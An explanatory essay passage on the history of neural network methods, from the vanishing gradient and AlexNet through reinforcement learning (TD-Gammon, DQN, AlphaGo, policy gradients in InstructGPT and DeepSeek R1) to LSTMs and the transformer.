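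Support vector machines also took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a more developed theory, as Hinton and his co-authors acknowledged. Training one finds the single best solution, while a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. Someone with a modest dataset and no special interest in neural networks had good reason to choose a support vector machine.

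In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton describes a bet from 1995. Larry Jackel, who ran the adaptive systems group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both were wrong, but for a long time the networks excelled at only a narrow range of tasks. In workshop slides from 2008, LeCun listed handwriting, face detection and recognizing objects from a few classes, given plenty of training images.

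Some of the resistance to neural networks had little to do with error rates. In the new preface to a reprint of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around 2012, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

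### The vanishing gradient

Outside convolutional networks, adding layers rarely helped, although it should have made networks more capable. One reason lies in the chain-rule calculation from the previous section, which multiplies the error signal at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. The logistic function, also called a sigmoid, has a slope of h(1 − h), which is never more than 0.25.

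In a chain of units with weights of 1, each layer therefore passes back at most a quarter of the signal it receives. After ten layers the most that can be left is

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about a millionth. The bottom layer then learns about a million times more slowly than the top one. If the units have outputs of 0.9, the slope is only 0.09, and ten layers shrink the signal nearly 30 billion times. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient.

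Larger weights look like an obvious remedy, since a weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25. But large weights also produce large totals, and the sigmoid is almost flat when its total is far from zero. Consider a unit with 100 inputs of size 1 and random positive and negative weights:

- If the weights have a typical size of 1, they partly cancel and the total is typically about 10 above or below zero. The slope there is about 0.00005, so almost no signal gets through.
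- If their typical size is 0.1, the total is about 1 and the slope is about 0.2.
- If their typical size is 0.001, the slope is close to 0.25, but the signal shrinks a thousandfold on each connection because backpropagation multiplies it by the weight as well.

Starting weights therefore have to be smaller for units with more inputs, but not too small. Hinton said in his lecture that gradients had tended to vanish because the starting weights were typically too small. LeCun's team already set each unit's starting weights according to its number of inputs. It also used a steeper curve than the sigmoid, adjusted so that signals passed through a typical unit at about full strength. These choices may partly explain why convolutional networks avoided the worst of the problem.

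Hinton's group first got round the problem with pre-training. The network learned one layer at a time from unlabelled data, which gave backpropagation sensible starting weights that needed only small adjustments. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton tried pre-training on a standard speech benchmark, and their network got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong. The previous best was 24.4%, from an average of several models. Pre-training later turned out to be unnecessary for training deep networks, though it helped when labelled data was scarce.

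A simpler fix was to change the curve. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the total is positive, the unit is on and its slope is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself ten times is still 1. When the unit is off, its slope is zero and it learns nothing from that example, but other examples will switch it on. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, so it is not smooth in the sense Rumelhart and his colleagues meant, but it has a usable slope everywhere else. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on a set of small photographs. The version with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the one with a conventional S-shaped curve.

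Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. For each training example, the algorithm switches off a random half of the hidden units in a layer. No unit can then rely on particular other units, so each has to learn something useful alongside many different combinations of them. After training, all the units stay on and the network halves their outputs to compensate. Training with dropout takes about twice as many steps.

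### Hinton's list

In slides from 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why backpropagation had failed. He gave four reasons for what had been wrong in 1986:

1. Training would have needed thousands of times more labelled data.
2. It would also have needed computers millions of times faster.
3. Researchers had chosen the starting weights badly, or "in a stupid way".
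4. The sigmoid was the wrong curve for the units.

His earlier course slides gave smaller figures for the 1990s, with computers thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. A decade of faster computers explains some of the difference, but both sets of figures are rough estimates.

The last two items on the list did not depend on new technology. A programmer in 1986 could have replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU by changing one line of code. If such changes would have been enough on their own, the long wait after 1986 was mostly a failure to find a few good ideas. Otherwise, better ideas would have had little effect until there were larger datasets and faster computers.

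### Karpathy's 2022 replication

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the first of the two 1989 zip-code networks and tried to improve it with ideas from the following 33 years. The network was tiny by modern standards, with about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 adjustable numbers, and it learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original digits appear to be lost, so he used the same number of randomly chosen MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size.

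Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network came close to the original's results. On the test digits, the original made 102 mistakes, an error rate of 5.0%, and the copy made 82, or 4.09%. On the training digits, the original did better, with an error rate of 0.14% against the copy's 0.62%. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while the copy took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. Karpathy thought a graphics processor could make training another hundred times faster if the training procedure were changed to suit it.

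He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the network the same size.

| Version | Test mistakes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure for choosing between ten classes | 87 | 4.38% |
| And a modern rule for updating the weights (AdamW) | 72 | 3.59% |
| And training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
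| And dropout and ReLUs | 32 | 1.59% |

The number of mistakes fell by about 60%. The improved network was no slower at reading a digit, but it needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

The ideas that helped most were ways of coping with too little data. The biggest improvement came from shifting the images, which showed the network slightly different copies of each digit. Most of the last improvement came from dropout, since ReLUs alone made little difference, as one would expect in a network with so few layers, where the gradient has little room to vanish.

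More real data also helped. When Karpathy trained the plain 1989 network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before, its mistakes fell from 82 to 54. Adding the modern techniques cut them to 24. After that he found no more easy gains. A miniature vision transformer, a much newer design, did worse than the convolutional network at this size, and several other well-known inventions of the intervening years matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make more progress.

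The 60% figure probably overstates what someone could have achieved on the real zip codes. Le Cun and his colleagues reported that about half of their second network's errors came from digits that earlier software had cut out badly, and another quarter from wrong labels. No training technique can do much about a mislabelled digit, and MNIST probably has fewer of both faults. Karpathy also had to guess at some details, such as when he assumed that a square root was missing from the formula for the starting weights. The 1998 paper describes a rule without one.

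Even with these reservations, the replication is good evidence that better ideas could have helped in 1989, by perhaps a factor of two. It also suggests they would not have been enough, because a network of 1,000 neurons can't learn to recognise objects in photographs, no matter how good the training. But finding better ideas also depends partly on compute, because it takes many training runs to learn which techniques work. A workstation in 1989 took three days per run, so it could do about 120 in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do that many in three hours.

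Karpathy also asked how the networks of 2022 would look from 2055. He guessed that the later networks would be basically the same but about ten million times larger. His guess implies that no new paradigm will arrive by then, but the history of one method is weak evidence for that.

### ImageNet and graphics chips

Data on a much larger scale came from Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks. As a doctoral student, she had built a set of 9,000 labelled images and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied data. When she arrived at Princeton in 2007, she set out to cover every kind of object that people commonly see. She took about 22,000 categories from a database of English words and searched the web for pictures of each, though a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

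Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images for ImageNet. Hiring workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the finished collection. ImageNet appeared in 2009 and attracted little notice.

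To create interest, Li started an annual competition in 2010 with a smaller set of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs could name five objects for each picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner was barely better than the first. Hwang (2018) notes in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that no entry in either year got its error rate below 25%. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard.

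The graphics processing unit, or GPU, was developed for video games. It contains hundreds of small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use these processors for other calculations. GPUs suit convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at thousands of positions. No position has to wait for the result from another, so the work divides easily among many processors. Hinton's group was using CUDA for speech recognition by 2009, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. But investors disliked the expense of CUDA, and downloads declined for three years after 2009.

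### AlexNet's result

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Memory limited the size of the network each card could hold, so the team split AlexNet across the two. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. According to Understanding AI, an ordinary processor would have been hundreds of times slower.

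The training set had about 165 times as many examples as the one for LeCun's zip-code reader, but it was still too small for so many weights. The network overfitted badly without dropout, and the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored pieces of each image to reduce overfitting. ReLUs kept training times manageable, and the researchers wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using traditional units.

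AlexNet won the 2012 competition with an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet's figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger release of ImageNet. Five networks without the extra data got 16.4%, and a single one got 18.2%. But the runner-up had also combined several classifiers, and even a single AlexNet's error rate was eight percentage points lower. Years of work on hand-designed methods had brought the other leading groups that Hinton listed, from Oxford, Amsterdam and two French laboratories, to similar error rates, between 26.9% and 29.5%.

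Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Hwang gives more credit to the chips, arguing that the data would have achieved little earlier without enough computing power. AlexNet's result can't settle which mattered more, because it combined the data, the chips and newer techniques. It does show that the basic design was not what had been missing. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 better hardware, more layers and further technical advances had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

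### The four dates for backpropagation and the convolutional network

| Stage | Backpropagation | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 1980, Fukushima's neocognitron |
| First shown to work | 1986, the *Nature* paper | 1989, the zip-code reader |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 2012, AlexNet | 2012, AlexNet |
| In wide use | 2013 to 2014, among computer vision researchers | 2013 to 2014, among computer vision researchers |

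Backpropagation took 42 years to go from first statement to first lead, and the convolutional network took 32. If we instead time the convolutional network trained with backpropagation, which dates from 1989, the lag is 23 years.

The third date is the most open to dispute. Banks certainly cared about reading cheques, and if the 1995 test counts, the lags fall to 25 and 15 years. Another possible date for backpropagation is 2009, when Hinton's group took the lead on the speech benchmark. The right date is 1995 for a forecast about cheque reading, but 2012 is better for image recognition in general. This is because the cheque test compared whole systems, the best support vector machines were about level with LeNet-5 on single digits, and it took another 17 years to repeat the success on varied photographs.

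When a method came into wide use depends just as much on the field. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of AlexNet. But LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial character recognition systems already used networks trained with backpropagation. That was 14 years before such networks took the lead in recognizing photographs.

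## Reinforcement learning, from backgammon to reasoning models

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled in advance, but many tasks have no such labels. Someone who loses a game of backgammon after fifty moves knows the result, but not which move caused the loss. Reinforcement learning trains a program on results of this kind. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its weights to get more reward in future.

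The hard part of reinforcement learning is working out which of many actions deserve credit for a reward that comes only at the end. Value learning trains a program to estimate how good each situation or action is and then choose the best. Policy-gradient methods instead make each action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. Researchers had published both kinds of method by 1992. Several famous game-playing programs use value learning, and researchers now use policy gradients to train language models to reason.

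### Learning from the next prediction

Arthur Samuel of IBM described an early form of value learning in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). His program ran on an IBM 704, the same type of computer that simulated the first perceptron. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions using a weighted sum of board features, such as the difference in pieces. As it played, it used the difference between the scores of successive positions to correct the earlier score. After eight to ten hours of machine time, it played better than Samuel.

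Samuel had considered using a neural network, which he expected to lead to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks anyone could build in 1959 were tiny next to an animal's, so he chose a method that needed new programming for every task. In his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the program still could not outplay masters.

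Nobody had a good theory of why Samuel's way of learning worked until Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied it as a general method of prediction. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises the chance to 75%. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast it would make on a day like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

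Sutton gave an example in which learning from a later guess works better than learning from the real outcome. A player reaches an unfamiliar position in a game. It leads to a position that, from long experience, ends in a loss 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. A conventional method treats the unfamiliar position as a winning one, while a temporal-difference method compares it with the position that followed and correctly rates it as bad.

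### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins set out in his doctoral thesis in 1989, applies the same idea to actions. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. The number estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each action, the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

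Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest value in the table for any action b it could take there. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left, an action with a current value of 2. It receives a reward of 1 and enters a room where its two possible actions have values of 4 and 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the part in square brackets is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the new value of turning left is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The next action that brings the robot to the junction will gain value too, because a better option is now available there. In this way, the effect of a reward spreads backwards one step at a time.

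Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges on the correct values if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof applies only to tables, and they noted that the method might fail if the values were stored another way. This restriction was serious because backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a program has to estimate values for positions it has never met. A neural network can make these estimates, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will converge on the correct values.

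### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network anyway. His program, TD-Gammon, used a network with one hidden layer to estimate the likely outcome of a game from the current position. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule that changed the weights after each move:

w becomes w + α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

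Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, and gₜ is the gradient of that estimate with respect to the weights. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the rule raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, each earlier position counts half as much as the one after it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

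The network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, whereas games between people usually take 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units that received only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro had trained that earlier program on experts' games, and it had won a computer championship in 1989. When he added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the new program, it became much stronger than any earlier one, and it then played some of the best players in the world.

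| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Three leading players, two of them former world champions | 51 | 13 points behind |
| 2.0, 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | 7 points behind |
| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | 1 point behind |

These scores show near-parity, though *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) calls TD-Gammon superhuman. Some experts did think TD-Gammon judged complicated positions better than they did, and they changed their play because of it. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to an exposed point. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured another move, and within a few years the old one had almost vanished from tournaments.

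### Why the success did not spread to other games

Early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Tesauro had already pointed out several reasons backgammon was unusually easy to learn by self-play, most of them involving the dice. Random rolls push the program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program can keep repeating similar games and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. Backgammon games also end even when both sides play at random, partly because the pieces mostly move forward. In some other games, random players might continue forever and never receive a reward.

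The dice also mean that a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only a little. In chess, every position is won, lost or drawn with perfect play, and moving one pawn can change the result. Finally, a simple weighted sum of the raw board was enough to play backgammon better than a typical human beginner, which gave the network something to build on. Tesauro doubted it would have a similar starting point in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

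Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of the success was due to the game itself. They used a similar network, with about 4,000 weights all starting at zero, but without temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. Their program made small random changes to the weights and played the altered network against the current champion. If the altered network won clearly enough, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards those of the altered network. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences.

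They concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but was not essential. "Not essential" goes too far if it refers to TD-Gammon's full strength, since their program lost 60% of its games to a moderate program, while TD-Gammon played nearly as well as a world champion. But the experiment shows that even a very crude learner can make progress at backgammon, so success there was weak evidence that Tesauro's method would work elsewhere.

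Researchers also had a mathematical reason for caution. By 1997, they had shown that Q-learning and similar methods could diverge when combined with a neural network, meaning their estimates move further and further from the truth. According to Mnih and colleagues, most of the field then concentrated on weighted sums of features, which Samuel had used in 1959. As with support vector machines in the same decade, researchers preferred a more limited method with better guarantees.

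### The Atari player

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind returned to Tesauro's approach, wondering what two decades of better hardware and newer networks could add to it. They trained a convolutional network to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Its input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was a Q-value for each possible action. The team gave the network no hand-designed features. They used fast graphics-chip code from the AlexNet project, and cropped the screens to squares only because that code required it.

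Such a network is hard to train because successive screens are almost identical and the program's own choices determine what it sees next. If moving left starts to look best, most of the new examples come from the left of the screen, and the network may lose what it had learned about the right. Experience replay addresses both problems by storing recent play and training the network on random samples from it. The Atari player kept the last million frames and drew 32 examples at a time. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which improved on the method by choosing more useful samples, credits experience replay to Long-Ji Lin's 1992 work. Lin had used it with Q-learning and a small neural network, though not on raw images.

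The other difficulty is that the network supplies its own targets. Suppose it values an action at 10 and the Q-learning target, which depends on its estimate for the next screen, is 12. A training step raises the 10 to 11. But the next screen looks much the same, so the estimate for that screen also rises by about 1 and the target goes up to nearly 13. The gap has barely closed, and further steps can keep pushing both estimates up. DeepMind's 2015 version added a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the targets. Each copy stays frozen for a fixed number of training steps before a fresh one replaces it.

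The 2013 system played seven games. The table gives average scores for five of them.

| Game | Best earlier reinforcement learner | DeepMind's network | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

It beat all earlier methods on six games, but an evolutionary method did better on Space Invaders. It also beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Compared with people, it did worst on games that need a long-term strategy.

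Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported results on 49 games. The new version did better than the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it passed the paper's threshold for "human-level", which was 75% of a professional games tester's score on a scale where random play counts as zero. The tester had about two hours of practice per game, while the program had the equivalent of 38 days, and the team trained a separate network for each game. The program made very little progress on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning.

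Still, the design and settings were the same for every game, which counters the old suspicion that the combination worked only in backgammon. Replay, the old fix, mattered as much as the new hardware. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched off replay.

### AlphaGo

Tesauro's approach had produced disappointing results in games including Go, which has no dice and a vast number of positions. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. One of its networks first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program used both kinds of network to decide which lines of play to explore.

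The human games gave AlphaGo the sensible starting point that Tesauro had thought a self-taught Go program would lack. But they weren't strictly necessary. In 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them by using search to find better moves than its network would choose alone. Value learning was only part of the reason AlphaGo won, as it also used a policy gradient to improve its choice of moves during self-play.

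### Policy gradients

The basic policy-gradient method comes from Ronald Williams, one of the three authors of the 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called it REINFORCE. It works on units that behave partly at random. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the logistic function of its weighted total, the rule is

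w becomes w + α(r − b)(y − p)x

Here x is the input on the connection, y is the output the unit happened to produce, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The rule looks much like Rosenblatt's for the perceptron, except that in his rule y was the right answer rather than the unit's own output.

For example, a unit with one input of 1 and a weight of 0.405 has p = 0.6, or a 60% chance of outputting 1. If it outputs 1 and α and b are both 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the weight by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and the chance of the same output next time rises to 62%. A reward of 0 lowers the weight by 0.1, and the chance falls to 58%.

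Williams proved that, on average, such steps follow the gradient of the expected reward. The program does not need to know how its actions lead to rewards. He also showed how to combine the rule with backpropagation, and gave a version for tasks with many actions and a single reward at the end. That version makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes. The useful actions stand out only over many attempts, so learning can be very slow.

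### Human ratings and checkable answers

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers call the first stage of its training, on enormous amounts of text, pretraining. (Hinton's group used the same name for a different, layer-by-layer procedure in its speech work.) A pretrained model can continue almost any piece of writing, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

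In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve on this with InstructGPT. People ranked different answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for a descendant of Williams's method. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used human comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari players. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out in November 2022.

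For some tasks a computer can check the answer, so the reward needs no human opinion. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this well. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published many more with its R1 model in January 2025. R1's reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct for mathematics problems and whether the code passed tests for programming problems.

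DeepSeek had its model attempt each problem several times and used the average reward as the baseline. If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above the baseline and becomes more likely, while the other three are 0.25 below it and become less likely. DeepSeek reported that an experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a competition for strong American school students without seeing any worked solutions during this stage of training.

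The old method suddenly worked because the model's starting score was already 15.6%. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the baseline and the weights don't change. A network with random weights that picks from 50,000 words would produce a particular ten-word answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would never get a reward. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in six or seven attempts gets rewards regularly. It can also already use the language and do a good deal of mathematics, so further training only has to make its better lines of reasoning more common.

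Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues instead that the methods behind the big advances in language models already existed by the 1990s, and that each advance came from a new source of data. For reasoning models, the new source was "verifiers", tools such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's output. The article is an opinion piece, but it is right about the age of the method. Its explanation falls short because calculators and compilers were also available in 1992, but nobody yet had a model whose attempts were worth checking.

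### The four dates for both lines

| Stage | Value learning | Policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1959, Samuel's checkers paper | 1992, Williams's article |
| First shown to work | 1959, the same program | By 1992, on small problems |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 1992 in backgammon; 2013 across several games | 2022, InstructGPT |
| In wide use | After 2015, among researchers training game-playing programs | From late 2022 in chatbots; 2025 in reasoning models |

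Reasonable estimates of value learning's lag vary unusually widely, depending on the start and end points. It was four years from Sutton's general account in 1988 to TD-Gammon, and 54 from Samuel's paper to the Atari player. For Q-learning alone, it was 24 years from Watkins's thesis to the 2013 Atari result. That is probably the most useful figure because it follows one method from its statement to a lead on varied tasks. A forecaster who saw TD-Gammon's lead in 1992 and expected other games to follow soon would have been wrong by about two decades.

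InstructGPT used policy gradients 30 years after Williams's 1992 article, or 36 years after the first of his technical reports, in 1986. The reasoning model o1 came 32 years after the article. The method then spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, and in late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use reinforcement learning to train their newest models. Other companies could follow so soon because they already had strong pretrained models and the method had been in print since 1992.

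## From the LSTM to the transformer and ChatGPT

DeepSeek's R1 and its rivals are transformers, a type of neural network that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017. The transformer outperformed earlier machine translation methods in the paper that introduced it. The method it displaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), was published in 1997 and took about 16 years to outperform its own rivals. Both networks process sequences such as speech and text, so the type of task does not explain why the LSTM took longer.

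### How an LSTM remembers

A recurrent network reads a passage one word at a time. It combines each word with its hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the earlier words, to produce the next hidden state. Training it by backpropagation on a 100-word passage is like training a 100-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so the vanishing gradient is correspondingly severe. The error signal can also grow until training becomes unstable. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps.

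Only a factor of exactly 1 keeps the signal steady. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, achieved this with a memory cell that passes its state to the next step through a fixed connection with a weight of 1.0. The cell adds new information to its state instead of recalculating it:

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here s(t) is the state at step t, g(t) is the new information available, and i(t) is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that information enters the state. An output gate, also a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the state the rest of the network receives. The network learns the weights of both gates from examples.

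In a network predicting the next word after "The keys that the man left on the table", one cell might record whether the subject is plural. At "keys", its input gate is close to 1 and the state rises from 0 to 1. The gate stays close to 0 over the next seven words, so "man" and "table" barely change the state. Then the output gate opens, and the network can predict "are" rather than "is". If the prediction is wrong, the error signal travels back along the chain of additions to "keys" at full strength. Without an input gate, a single weight would have to let "keys" in and keep "man" out, and training would keep adjusting it in opposite directions.

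Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM only on artificial data. They needed harder problems than earlier researchers had used, because they found that guessing weights at random solved many of the old ones faster than the methods proposed for them. The LSTM learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. It always learned one invented grammar, usually after about 10,000 sequences, according to *Long Short-Term Memory*, an introduction from Willamette University. An older method sometimes learned it after about 100,000.

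The original cell had no way to clear its state, which was a problem for long streams of text. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1.

### Speech recognition and Google Translate

In 2009 an LSTM from Schmidhuber's group won competitions in reading joined-up handwriting. In 2013 Alex Graves, Mohamed and Hinton tried stacks of LSTM layers on a speech benchmark and got 17.7% of the sounds wrong, the lowest error rate reported until then. Hinton's group had got 23.0% wrong on the same benchmark in 2009. By 2015 Google was using LSTMs to transcribe speech on phones.

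Translation took longer. The standard systems used statistics from existing translations to translate short phrases, then pieced the results together. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), neural translators had usually been less accurate than these systems on very large datasets. They were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of the sentence.

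Google's new system had an encoder of eight LSTM layers to read the original sentence and a decoder of eight more to write the translation. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. The team therefore added each layer's input to its output, which gives the error signal an additive path between layers, much like the one the LSTM cell provides between words. In side-by-side comparisons on simple, isolated sentences, human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in the new system's translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) tested Google's public service in December 2016, soon after Google had moved it to the neural system.

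Training was still awkward because an LSTM cannot process a word until it has finished the previous one. Wu and his co-authors spread each copy of the network over eight graphics chips, with roughly one layer per chip, so that a layer could start on the first words while the layer below was still reading later ones. Reading a sentence in both directions helps translation, but they limited this to the bottom layer. If every encoder layer had done it, each would have had to wait for the one below to finish the whole sentence, and only two chips could have worked at once.

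### Attention

Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size list of numbers, and they translated long sentences poorly. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word, and the decoder takes a weighted average of those lists for each word it writes.

Suppose the decoder is translating "the black cat" into French and has written "le". A small learned network scores how relevant each English word is to the next French word. The decoder then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

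| English word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| black | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The average is mostly information about "cat", so the decoder can write "chat" before it translates "black". Every step in this calculation has a usable gradient, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model. Google's 2016 system used this kind of attention to connect its two stacks of LSTMs.

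### How the transformer works

If attention can fetch information from any word directly, a network may not need a recurrent state to carry it along. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a sentence attend to each other as follows:

1. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and adds another list that encodes its position, since attention alone takes no account of word order.
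2. From each word's list it computes three more, using learned weights. They are a query (what this word is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the information it passes on).
3. To score how relevant word B is to word A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
4. It turns A's scores into weights, as in the table above, and uses them to average the values of all the words.
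5. A small ordinary network processes the result for each word separately.

A transformer repeats this over several layers and, like Google's LSTM translator, adds each layer's input to its output.

The transformer suits graphics chips because it can process all the words in a layer at the same time. In a recurrent network, the state at word 500 depends on the state at word 499, so a 500-word text takes 500 steps in a row no matter how many processors are available. A transformer computes the scores for all pairs of words together in one large matrix multiplication, so the number of steps in a row depends on the number of layers instead of the length of the text. This advantage applies to training, when the whole text is already known and the model can predict every word at once, each from the words before it. A transformer still generates new text one word at a time.

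The drawback of attention is that the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. A text of 1,000 words has a million pairs of words to score, and one of 10,000 words has 100 million.

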